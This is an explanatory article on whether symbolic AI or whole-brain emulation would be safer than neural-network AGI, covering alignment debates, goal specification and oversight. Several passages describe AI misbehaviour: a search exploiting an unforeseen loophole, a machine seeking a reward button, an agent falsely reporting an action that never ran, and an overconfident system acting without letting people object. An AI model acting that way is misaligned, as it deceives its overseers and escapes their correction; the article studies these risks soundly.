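# Whether symbolic AI or whole-brain emulation would be safer than neural-network AGI

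## The three ways of building AGI and what "safer" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do. Debates about building one safely usually compare three routes. Symbolic AI, also known as GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), reasons by applying explicit rules to symbols that people write or design. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. Whole-brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. An upload is the person, or copy of a person, that a human brain emulation runs.

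Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks. Some researchers believe AGI would be less dangerous if it were built through symbolic AI or whole-brain emulation instead. Others think neural networks are no more dangerous than the other two, or are the safest of the three. Part of the disagreement is over terms, because "GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI, another name for symbolic AI) covers several kinds of machine and "safer" can mean two different things.

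### Symbolic AI

A symbolic system has a store of facts, a store of rules, and an inference procedure that applies the rules to the facts. A small program for checking prescriptions might contain these:

- Fact 1: amoxicillin is a penicillin.
- Fact 2: Ana is allergic to penicillins.
- Fact 3: Ana's doctor has prescribed amoxicillin for her.
- Rule 1: if drug D belongs to class C, and patient P is allergic to class C, then D is unsafe for P.
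- Rule 2: if D is unsafe for P, and a doctor has prescribed D for P, then alert the pharmacist.

The inference procedure looks for facts that fit the "if" part of a rule. Facts 1 and 2 fit rule 1, with amoxicillin as D, penicillins as C and Ana as P, so the program adds the fact that amoxicillin is unsafe for Ana. That new fact and fact 3 fit rule 2, so the program alerts the pharmacist. Anyone who doubts the alert can trace it back through the rules and facts that led to it and find any that are wrong.

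If nobody entered fact 1, the program issues no alert and has no way to detect that the fact is missing. An AGI built this way would need facts and rules for everything a competent adult knows, or a designed method of acquiring them.

### Neural networks

A neural network takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output, so software first converts text or images into numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer can.

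Developers do not know in advance which weights they want. They choose a loss function L, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples, and then lower it by gradient descent. The gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and each step moves the weights a little way downhill:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

where η is the step size. Take a network with one weight, which multiplies its input by w. For the input 2 the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1, so the network outputs 2. The squared error is (2w − 6)² = 16, and its slope is 4(2w − 6) = −16. With η = 0.05 the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28, and further steps bring it close to 3. A large language model goes through the same procedure with billions of weights or more. An algorithm called backpropagation works out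 all the slopes in one sweep from the last layer back to the first, and the loss measures how poorly the network predicted the next piece of text.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Developers give the network a task x, let it produce an answer y, and score the answer with a reward r(y). The score may come from human raters, from a second network trained to imitate raters, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. In the simplest version the update is

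w ← w + η · r(y) · ∇log p(y|x)

where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to that answer. High-scoring answers become more likely. Practical versions subtract an average score first, so that below-average answers become less likely.

Developers choose the data, the loss and the reward, but no one writes a goal into the system. Training finds a set of weights that does well on the loss and reward. Many different sets would do about equally well in training but could behave differently elsewhere.

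### Whole-brain emulation

The standard description of the third route comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop the year before. They distinguish emulation from mere simulation. Suppose a brain's state x(t) changes by some rule f that also takes in sensory input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and that the state produces behaviour O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same behaviour for the same inputs and starting state. It emulates the brain only if its internal rule is also f, up to a relabelling of the states. (Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so in practice an emulation need only stay within the range of what the original might have done.)

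The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

The roadmap has three steps.

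The first step, scanning, destroys the brain. Technicians chemically fix it, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice, in practice with an electron microscope. Most workshop participants thought the images would need a resolution of about 5×5×50 nanometres, since the thinnest axons are around 50 nanometres across.

Translation turns the images into a model. Software corrects distortions and noise, traces each cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses, classifies the cells and estimates how strongly each connection acts. The results go into a database of parts, and a mathematical model of neurons describes how those parts change.

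Simulation then runs the model. It needs enough memory, processing power and internal bandwidth, along with a simulated body and surroundings so that the brain has something to sense and move.

How much detail the model needs is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels, from "classic AI" at the top, where the model represents information directly, down to quantum interactions inside molecules. Models at lower levels require less understanding but far more computing power. In an informal poll, workshop participants settled on levels 4 to 6, from networks of spiking neurons down to concentrations of chemicals inside cells, though two thought that protein-level detail might be necessary at first. The project assumes what the roadmap calls scale separation, meaning that detail below some size stops affecting the behaviour of the whole. If brains have no such cut-off above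 the molecular scale, the project may be infeasible.

Sandberg and Bostrom also held that builders would need little understanding of the brain as a whole. They would need the parts and the local rules, and intelligence would follow whether or not anyone could explain it. In the safety debate, this counts both for and against emulation, because emulation looks possible without a theory of the mind but success would not supply one.

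In the translation step, researchers have to guess at what they cannot measure, as work on fruit flies shows. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes a 2024 model built on a wiring map of 139,255 neurons. The modellers took the connections and the number of contacts from the map, but gave every neuron the same electrical properties, because nobody can measure them cell by cell. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity reached the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Tests on living flies confirmed some of the model's other predictions and contradicted some. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore extend the 2008 steps with recordings of the living brain at work, both to fit the model and to check it.

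### Three uses of the word "GOFAI"

In its narrowest sense, GOFAI means hand-coded knowledge, as in the prescription program or Cyc, a decades-long effort to encode common sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AGI, mocked the idea in a 2007 parable, *Artificial Addition*. He imagines a world where people can add but don't know how they do it. Their calculators are giant tables of sums typed in by experts, and two hundred plus two hundred returns an error because nobody has entered numbers that large. Engineers propose storing more sums or having the machine gather them from the web. Real calculators work without stored sums because their designers understood addition.

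Other people use "GOFAI" for any system whose learning and decision procedures are designed to be understood, even if its knowledge comes from data. "Designed-algorithm AI" is a clearer name for this. *Artificial Addition* gives the example of Bayesian networks, which represent probabilities as a graph of causes and effects. A burglar alarm suggests a burglary, but learning that there was a small earthquake nearby makes a burglary less likely. Probability handles this easily, while ordinary first-order logic handles it badly because a new premise can never cancel a conclusion that already follows. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one night in a hundred, independently, and that either one always sets off the alarm. Given the alarm, the chance of a burglary is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 50%. Given the earthquake as well, it drops back to 1%. A program can estimate these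 probabilities from records, and a person can still say what each one means.

People also stretch the word to cover neuro-symbolic AI, which combines trained networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, used networks to suggest moves and judge positions, while a hand-written search procedure explored possible continuations. Mixing the approaches is an old idea. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, rejected both purely symbolic and purely network-based approaches in *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy* (1991).

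An argument for the safety of one kind of symbolic AI may not hold for another. A person can read hand-coded rules one at a time. A designed algorithm has a readable procedure but may contain millions of learned quantities, and a hybrid is as opaque as its neural network wherever it relies on that network. So the claim that symbolic AI would be transparent is close to true by definition for a small rule base, but it needs a good deal of argument for any system likely to reach AGI.

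Yudkowsky rejected hand-coded knowledge bases, but he wanted an AI whose workings its makers understood. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) divided a mind into five designed levels (code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation). In the parable, Yudkowsky is equally critical of the other two routes. Some of the engineers want to scan a brain and copy the circuits that do addition, and others want to train a neural network that adds without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky treats both as ways to avoid working out what addition is.

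### Safer against what, and safer when

People who compare the routes worry about three main dangers. The system might competently pursue the wrong goals. It might do exactly what its operators want when they want something terrible. Its makers might lose control of it by accident, through a bug, a bad scan or abilities that nobody expected. The routes may rank differently on each danger. An upload of a kind person might have better goals than a machine built from scratch, but Eth (2017) notes in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that unethical people might also have the means to get themselves uploaded.

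Even with the dangers settled, "Which is safer?" can mean which system would be safer if it were finished and worked, or which would be safer to pursue, given everything that might happen on the way. Eth calls it naive to aim simply for whichever kind of AGI would be safest if completed first, because work on one kind also speeds up others.

His main example is neuromorphic AI, which uses the brain's working principles without copying any particular brain. Technology that brings emulation closer will often bring neuromorphic AI closer too, although emulation depends more on detailed knowledge of the brain and neuromorphic AI depends more on a conceptual understanding of how it works. According to Eth, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought neuromorphic AGI was the most dangerous kind because it would be messy like a brain but lack a particular person's compassion. Bostrom therefore suggested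 that promoting AGI built from scratch might be better, even if emulation would be safer in itself.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if emulation arrives first, 10% if AGI built from scratch does, and 30% if neuromorphic AGI does. Emulation is then the safest system. But suppose that a push for emulation has only a 50% chance of producing emulation first, with a 40% chance of neuromorphic AGI and a 10% chance of AGI built from scratch. The overall risk of the push is

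0.5 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 15.5%

which is worse than the 10% from going straight for AGI built from scratch. Eth accepts the logic and disputes the inputs. He favours work that speeds up emulation relative to neuromorphic AI, and would count it a mistake to speed up both alike.

The risk of whole-brain emulation also includes what comes after it, since even a harmless emulation might be followed by a more powerful artificial system. Bostrom took this as a reason to prefer one dangerous transition to two, while Eth thinks emulations would handle the later transition better than biological humans could.

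Eth's category of AGI built from scratch includes both current machine learning and idealised designed agents, so his ranking cannot show whether a symbolic system would be safer than a neural network. A large trained network is artificial, but it is also messy and hard to understand, which was Bostrom's complaint about neuromorphic AI.

### How the debate arose

The split between symbolic and neural-network AI is older than the worry about safety. In a mailing-list post, *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that classical AI treats symbols as the basic units of computation, while connectionism holds that nobody can explicitly program intelligence. In his 2008 essay *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, he argued that the choice between them was a false one. MinibearRex (2012), reintroducing the essay to readers of the forum LessWrong, summarized its point as being that these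 are just two of many possible designs.

Early alignment research, the attempt to make an AI's goals match human ones, mostly concerned explicitly coded agents, sometimes a "seed AI" that would rewrite its own source code. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, was the centre of this work. Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, covers topics such as realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proven) and value specification. These are questions for someone who expects to design an agent's reasoning and state its goals, though a theory of reliable agents does not require hand-written rules.

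MIRI considered emulation but chose to focus on software built from scratch, partly because it seemed hard to complete an emulation before someone reverse-engineered the brain's methods (*MIRI's Approach*, 2015). This reason is about which system would come first, so it would hold even if an emulation were perfectly safe.

During the 2010s, neural networks overtook hand-designed methods in image recognition, speech, translation and Go, and after 2020 large language models did the same in open-ended writing and programming. Alignment researchers then had to work out which of their conclusions applied to any powerful agent and which applied only to an agent with an explicit goal in its code, and they still disagree about this.

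As of late 2026, every leading general-purpose AI system is built on trained neural networks, though researchers disagree about whether any of them is AGI yet. No purely symbolic system competes with them across a comparable range of tasks. Symbolic methods are still widely used for proof checking, planning and search, often in combination with a neural network.

Emulation is much further off. The start-up Eon Systems announced a fruit-fly "upload" in March 2026, but after more fly-brain demonstrations followed, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by a researcher who spent a year studying the question, says human emulation is plausible within the next few decades, but not the next few years.

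## The case for symbolic or explicitly designed AI

People who want AGI built from designed parts usually reason as follows:

1. A powerful enough AI could do damage that nobody can reverse, so its makers must be very confident in it before they run it.
2. Testing cannot give them that confidence by itself.
3. They therefore need to understand why the system works.
4. They will understand it only if they build it by methods that keep it understandable.

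Only the fourth premise supports designed AI over neural networks. Someone can accept the first three and still favour neural networks, hoping that researchers will learn to understand them after training.

### Understanding a system before running it

In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares of MIRI argued for the first three premises. He granted that trial and error had produced many useful applications of neural networks. But he thought people would need unusually high confidence in a machine smarter than its makers before they began testing it online, and that trial and error alone could not provide that confidence.

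His example is a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. A genetic algorithm makes many candidate designs, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. Human engineers build oscillators with capacitors, but one of the algorithm's solutions had none. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit passed the test, but it would have failed without that computer nearby.

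More testing in simulation would not have exposed the problem, because the experimenters would have built a virtual board with only the features they thought relevant, and those would not have included radio reception. Soares concluded that test results are essential, but that people also need to know how the search works and why they should expect it to find only satisfactory solutions.

Gradient descent is also a search, and nobody writes the weights it finds, so the example is a reason not to trust a neural network on test results alone. But it is not a reason to prefer symbolic AI, because a symbolic planner that searches through millions of plans could find something just as unexpected, even if every line of its code is readable. Soares wrote that MIRI drew no distinction between types of AI software, though he expected any highly reliable system to need at least some components built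 from the ground up for safety and transparency.

Soares also proposed testing whether people understand a problem by asking whether they could write a program to solve it if they had a computer the size of Jupiter. Chess has passed this test since 1950, when Claude Shannon explained how to program a computer to play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the human world champion, came 46 years later. It could not search every line, but it built on the same idea. In 1836, by contrast, Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and a chess move does not. Nobody with Poe's knowledge was ready to write a chess program. Soares thought that AI researchers in 2015 were similarly unready to program a machine that reliably pursues a goal in the real world.

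In the comments, Jacob Cannell objected that AI resembles computer graphics, where the best systems are too complicated to analyse formally and people judge them by experiment. He suggested testing safety on a population of a hundred childlike AGIs and passing on the safest designs as the population grew. Soares answered with the example of 1970s expert systems, which applied many ad hoc rules to curated facts. Their builders could have said that an uncertain world required complicated heuristics. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which include Bayesian networks, and one theory replaced a whole class of special cases. Cannell replied that graphical models had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that hand-written rules had dominated the rest for decades until neural networks came along.

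Events since 2015 have favoured Cannell on capability. General-purpose systems came from training larger networks, without the missing theory. This weakens the safety argument less than the capability argument, because a system can work without anyone knowing why and still not deserve trust with irreversible decisions.

### The Friendly AI plan

In the 2000s the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had a plan that would have satisfied all four premises. A LessWrong commenter reconstructed it in 2025 from old papers and a copy of the institute's website from about 2006.

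A small team of mathematically minded researchers would first work out a theory of reflective reasoning, which would describe how an agent should reason about itself and the agents it might become. They would then write a goal into the program. Yudkowsky's candidate was "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought about it longer. The team would start with an imperfect approximation of this goal and add temporary safeguards, which Yudkowsky called "hacky guardrails". Finally, they would switch on a seed AI, and the theory would guarantee that each time the AI rewrote itself, the new version kept the old one's goal.

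The plan called for proof because small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite independently has a 99.9% chance of preserving the goal, the chance that the original goal survives 1,000 rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

People would need to understand only the first version of the AI, the goal and the proof, even if what the AI learned later was as tangled as the inside of a neural network.

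This works only if the goal and the procedure for choosing actions stay separate from the machine's knowledge. Another commenter sketched such a design. One module turns sense data into beliefs, with a known format and update rule. A second module generates possible actions, which are then scored by a written utility function that gives every outcome a number. People could study each module and try to prove theorems about how the modules behave together. Large language models lack these divisions because training mixes what the model knows and how it decides in the same weights.

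Even in a designed agent, goals and beliefs would not be perfectly separate. Suppose a machine built to make paperclips comes to believe that it lives in a simulation, and that the people running the simulation will make real paperclips if it takes a particular strange action. It will take that action even though its goal is exactly the one its makers wrote, so they would have to check its beliefs as well as its goal.

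Nobody has built a seed AI of this kind, and the theory it requires is unfinished, so the plan has never had a test.

### Restricting how a system is built

*Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (Byrnes, 2025) responds to a 2022 tweet in which Yudkowsky complained about billions of inscrutable numbers. It poses a dilemma for anyone who holds the fourth premise: either programmers write facts such as "tires are usually black" into the source code, or the program learns them. If programmers write them, the code becomes enormous and fills up with exceptions (muddy tires don't look black), until nobody can understand it as a whole. If the program learns them, the code people write may be short and clear, but that was already true of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion learned weights.

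A commenter called Connor, probably Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, replied with an engineering rule of thumb that people who want a complex artefact to be secure should restrict how they build it, because it is much harder to build an arbitrary artefact by arbitrary methods and secure it afterwards. Programmers who use a suitable formal language and good patterns can often prove a program secure without much trouble. If they download a program file from the internet whose author had no such aim, they may be unable to prove even minimal things about it. Connor thought 175 billion trained weights were more like the downloaded file.

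Connor used the Collatz conjecture to show how quickly simple systems become hard to analyse. The procedure starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats. Starting from 6, this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved it. A messy program could easily contain a problem like this, so Connor advised using methods of construction that never produce one.

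Connor originally wrote that nobody could prove anything about the Collatz problem, and other commenters corrected him. Mathematicians have proved that for every sufficiently large n, at least n^0.84 of the numbers from 1 to n reach 1. Computers have also checked every number up to 2⁷¹, so the conjecture holds for any starting number that fits in 64 bits, the usual size of an integer in a program. Connor accepted the correction and said he had meant only that proofs of simple things often take far more work than outsiders expect.

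The 64-bit case helps his argument, because limiting the size of the numbers is a restriction on how the program is built that turns an open problem into a settled one. A programmer could also stop the loop after 10,000 steps. The program would then certainly halt, whether or not the conjecture is true, but it would leave any number that needed more steps unresolved. Another commenter made the same point more generally, saying that it is very easy to write a program that definitely halts, but that nobody can even make a good guess about whether some programs found elsewhere will halt.

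Ordinary software gives the argument some support. Programming languages that check every use of memory rule out a large class of security holes in every program written in them. But memory safety has an exact definition, and a memory-safe program may still do great harm. An AGI would also keep learning, so the restriction would have to cover what it learned as well as its original code. One reply to Byrnes's dilemma imagined a learning algorithm that stores every concept in a known format and uses it in a known way, even if it learns a billion of them. No one has produced such an algorithm for general intelligence.

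### Neuro-symbolic proposals

Many current advocates of symbolic methods want to combine them with neural networks. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports a talk by Marcus, an AI researcher known for criticizing the idea that larger networks will lead to AGI. He said that nobody can really align large language models, because they lack models of the world and do not reliably follow instructions. Even when developers tell them not to, they hallucinate, or make things up, and may harm people. Marcus called for "a much stronger solution to the alignment problem".

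In the 2026 Antithesis interview *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus argues that AGI will need symbolic techniques alongside neural networks. He adds that AI companies have quietly begun to use them, for example in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. An article from City St George's, University of London, recommends a similar combination for reliability. It argues that correcting models after training is becoming far more expensive, and that programmers find errors harder to trace as a model's reasoning gets longer. It proposes also teaching the model explicit logical rules, such as one linking rain to wet things outdoors.

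Suppose a company lets a language model buy office supplies and tells it never to spend more than €500 without approval. The model may fail to follow the instruction, but if ordinary software rejects every unapproved order above €500, no single order can exceed the limit. The model could still place ten orders of €90, which the software can prevent by checking the total as well. A rule against harming people is much harder to enforce because something has to recognise harm, and the best available recogniser is probably another neural network, which would make the rule only as reliable as that network.

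Claude Code is a good example of a useful hybrid, but it is weaker evidence that hybrids are safer, because a trained network still decides what the program should do. AlphaGo's success at Go likewise provides little evidence about alignment.

Ben Goertzel makes a more detailed proposal in his 2026 essay *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*. He has worked on AGI for decades, and the essay promotes his own systems. Hyperon is an AGI framework that joins several kinds of AI around a shared store of knowledge, and SingularityNET and ASI:Chain are the blockchain-based networks on which he wants to run it.

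| Part of Hyperon | What it does | What a person could examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AtomSpace | stores knowledge as a network of linked items | the items, by querying the store |
| PLN (Probabilistic Logic Networks) | draws uncertain conclusions from stored knowledge | the chain of inferences behind a conclusion |
| MOSES | evolves programs and tests them | the candidate programs |
| ECAN | divides the system's attention among the items | how attention moves |
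| Neural networks | learn patterns from data | mostly weights and behaviour |

PLN's rule for deduction shows what it means to read an inference. Suppose the system knows that 90% of a town's couriers cycle, that 80% of its cyclists own helmets, that 20% of all residents cycle and that 30% of all residents own helmets. Cyclists with helmets make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the town, so the other 14% who own helmets come from the 80% who don't cycle, and 0.14 / 0.8 = 17.5% of non-cyclists have one. The system estimates the share of couriers with helmets as

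0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.175 ≈ 74%

The estimate assumes that being a courier makes no further difference once you know whether someone cycles. If employers give couriers free helmets, that assumption is false, and a person reading the calculation can find and change it. Finding the one bad inference among millions would be harder, and Hyperon also contains neural networks, whose assumptions aren't written out like this.

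Goertzel's wider case rests on seven conditions, which he calls hinges:

- whether AGI needs giant data centres
- whether people can see what it is doing
- how fast it improves itself
- whether someone can run off with a copy
- whether a large shared network stays ahead of such copies
- whether AI helps attackers more than defenders
- who is in charge of it, and how competent they are

Only the arguments about observability and the speed of self-improvement depend much on Hyperon's symbolic parts. Most of the others are about running AGI on a decentralised network, which people could also try with other kinds of AI. Goertzel also expects Hyperon to run on ordinary computers, which may make it more dangerous, because governments would have nothing conspicuous to monitor or shut down if AGI didn't need giant data centres. He accepts this, and thinks it makes an enforceable pause in AI development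 impossible.

He also lists weaknesses in his argument. A terrorist group with an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the main network might still use it to design a pathogen. A state might reproduce the network's advantages for itself. Rich participants might take control of the network's governance, which he calls an unsolved engineering problem.

As evidence that the approach works, Goertzel reports that his team has a scalable infrastructure for running all these kinds of AI together, and that its OmegaClaw agents have revised their own code. He gives no measured safety results and no comparison with a system made only of neural networks. He explains what people could inspect but leaves open whether they would catch a dangerous plan in time.

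One reader of the essay, who runs a small system of AI agents, doubted that the parts need to be readable. An agent had once fluently reported an action that never ran. In the reader's experience, the most useful safeguard was a separate layer that checked the actual result and ignored the agent's account. Developers can add such a layer to neural networks too.

### Writing down the goal

An explicit goal is useful only if someone can write down the right one. In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares illustrated how hard this is with the deliberately simple goal of maximizing the amount of diamond in the universe, with diamond defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. He said that nobody knew how to write a program that would do this, even for a computer the size of Jupiter connected to the internet and robotic factories.

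They could write it if the goal were a high score on an indestructible box that displays its score. The program would treat every possible computer program h, up to some length, as a hypothesis about how the box works. It would discard the hypotheses that disagree with what it has seen and weight the rest by simplicity, halving the weight for every extra bit of length ℓ(h). Then it would choose the plan a with the highest value of

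V(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(h)) · score_h(a)

where score_h(a) is the score that hypothesis h predicts for plan a. Say that two hypotheses survive, one 10 bits long and the other 12. A plan that scores 5 under the shorter and 0 under the longer is worth 5/1024, or about 0.0049. A plan that scores 4 and 8 is worth 4/1024 + 8/4096, or about 0.0059, so the program chooses it. The calculation uses only the predicted scores and never looks at what else is in the hypotheses.

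A program meant to make diamond isn't given a score for how much it makes, so it would have to find the carbon atoms in each future it predicts. But if its hypotheses about the world can be any program, nothing in them labels which parts represent carbon. Suppose the programmers instead design a model of the world with labelled atoms, and the machine then discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. "Carbon atom" is no longer a basic object in its best theory. The programmers need a way to carry the goal over to the new theory without changing it, and Soares knew of none. They could have a supervisor press a reward button whenever the machine seems to be making diamond, but the machine's goal would then be to get the button pressed.

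One commenter thought this difficulty came from imagining unlimited computing power. A real machine would keep several models of the world, as people do, and use the atomic one only when the extra precision justified the extra computation. Its builders would have to link the models reliably, but any AGI needs reliable links to function, so ordinary AI research would probably solve the problem. The argument may well be right for diamond, but it helps less with a goal such as human welfare, which people cannot define precisely even in everyday terms.

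Developers of neural networks also face the problem, since they have to choose rewards that stand in for what they want. People can read a written goal and argue about it before the machine runs, but its designers can't rely on examples to convey the difficult parts.

Supporters of designed AI can reply that the goal need not cover everything people value. Goertzel would settle at first for what he calls acatastrophe, meaning that the machine never destroys or egregiously harms humanity, however odd its other values. This goal is narrower, but someone would still have to define egregious harm in terms a machine could apply.

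Another way to narrow the goal is to build less powerful systems. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes building "predictably boundable systems" instead of directly aligned AGIs. (Despite the name, this does not involve copying a brain.) *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) sets out the company's later plans. In *All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies*, Leahy acknowledges that the approach is a plan for staying below AGI. Building AGI properly, he writes, would require much better formal verification, a far deeper theory of information, and answers to problems like P versus PSPACE, an open question about how the time a computation needs relates to the memory it needs. Jeremy Gillen, replying to him, worried that researchers could easily make weak systems legible without getting any closer to understanding powerful ones. Aiming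 for less powerful systems may therefore work well for tools, but it leaves the original problem unsolved for anyone who wants an AGI.

The remaining option is a goal that people can correct. The machine treats its instructions as an uncertain guide to what people want and checks with them when a mistake would do serious harm. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability that people want its plan, which would be worth 10, and a 20% probability that the plan would be a disaster, worth −100. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Asking first reduces the value by 1 but lets the machine drop a bad plan, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, and the machine asks. If its confidence that people want the plan rises to 99.9%, acting at once is worth 9.89 and asking is worth 8.99, so it acts without giving people a chance to object, even if its confidence is misplaced.

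Eli Sennesh, another commenter on *MIRI's Approach*, suggested a design that would avoid this. As the machine gained computing power and its model of the world grew, it would become less certain about its values and act more cautiously until people trained it further. Ideally, its designers could prove how quickly it would become more cautious. Sennesh offered this as a hope, and said it would first require a formal theory of how to act when unsure what is good.

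## The case for whole-brain emulation

Nobody yet knows how to write down a goal like human welfare so that a powerful machine would pursue it as intended. Supporters of emulation propose to avoid this task by copying a person whose values are already good enough and relying on that person's judgement.

### Inheriting a person's values

Eth points out that anyone who builds an AI from scratch must find a way to give a machine any chosen set of values, and must also describe human values in terms the machine can use. He calls specifying values such as fairness or happiness "a Herculean task". A team that emulates a nurse does not have to solve either problem. If the scan and the model are accurate, the upload will care about patients for the same reasons the nurse did, even if neither she nor the team could state those reasons.

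People also have long experience of human minds. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a 2011 talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, called emulations "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs". Eth expects psychology and psychiatry to help with screening uploads for antisocial tendencies, and no such body of knowledge exists for an unfamiliar kind of mind. He also thinks people could survive an early mistake. A single upload running at ordinary speed would be about as capable as any of the billions of people already alive, and none of them has managed to take over the world. (This is much less reassuring once there are many fast copies.)

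Supporters add that an emulation would probably either work well or barely work at all. A company building AI from scratch can neglect safety and still have a product that sells, so competition pushes it to neglect safety. Cutting corners on an emulation is more likely to produce a model that babbles, has seizures or does nothing. An emulation that can hold down a skilled job, they argue, must be so close to its original that its motives are close too, so commercial pressure would push developers towards a faithful copy.

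The argument depends on there being some people who deserve trust, a reliable way to pick them, and an accurate way to copy them. It doesn't require human values in general to be good. Salamon said that emulations "have our values" and added that this has its downsides, while showing a picture of marching soldiers.

### Uploads as the builders of later AI

Emulation would probably not be the last kind of AGI. Salamon argued that if human researchers can design an AGI, emulated researchers can design one sooner, so a world with emulations would soon have to deal with other AI. She thought that going through a period of emulation first would probably improve the odds of a good outcome.

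Her main reason was that uploads could have more time to work on safety. By her count, the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leading AI project had the same lead and could run uploads a thousand times faster than a biological brain, the uploads would have 4,000 years of their own time to work on safety before the rival caught up. The figure assumes that the work is all thinking, since running uploads faster doesn't speed up physical experiments.

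Uploads would also find it easier than biological researchers to monitor the AI programs they were testing. Faster computers let an experimental AI perform more steps before a biological researcher can react, but they speed up uploads too. Suppose an AI performs 10¹⁵ steps per second while an upload watches at normal human speed. On hardware ten times faster, the AI performs 10¹⁶ steps per second, but the upload also thinks ten times faster, so the AI still performs 10¹⁵ steps in each second the upload experiences.

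Eth also describes ways uploads could help with alignment directly. Some researchers hope to have AI learn values by watching people and getting their feedback, and fast uploads could supply much more behavior and feedback to learn from. Others have proposed connecting an AI to a human nervous system so that it carries out the person's wishes. Connecting an AI to a simulated brain would be easier than connecting it to a living one, and an upload might think fast enough for the combined system to keep up with other AI.

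He also argues that if a team of highly competent uploads could not build a safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed. This argument leaves out the two groups' circumstances, which could be worse for the uploads. Eth takes this point seriously in discussing *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a future economy in which uploads do almost all the work. Hanson expects most uploads to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people today. He also sees weaker evidence that they would be more law-abiding and better at preparing for disasters. But the economy he describes is far more competitive than today's, and Eth concedes that its firms might decide they can't afford AI safeguards.

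At a 2019 workshop summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of organisations that study existential risk, doubted that uploads could keep pace with AI. He compared the idea to helping horses compete with cars. The comparison is a good reason not to rely on uploads to compete with a more powerful AI that already exists, but Salamon and Eth mostly want uploads to do their work before such an AI is built.

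### A second dangerous transition

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues for facing one dangerous transition instead of two. As Eth reports the argument, an AI built from scratch can eventually become more powerful than any emulation, because the brain's layout limits what an emulation can do. Humanity will therefore have to get through the arrival of that AI at some point, and if the AI comes first and its arrival goes well, a later emulation poses little danger.

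Whether Eth's reply succeeds depends on how much safer uploads would make that arrival. Let e be the chance that the arrival of emulation ends in catastrophe. Let a be the chance that AI built from scratch does so if biological humans build it, and u the chance if uploads build it. Emulation first is the safer order when

(1 − e)(1 − u) > 1 − a

Suppose e is 5% and a is 20%. Then u has to be below 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 15.8%, so the uploads need to remove about a fifth of the later risk. If a is 6% and e is still 5%, u has to be below about 1.1%, so the uploads need to remove more than four-fifths of that risk.

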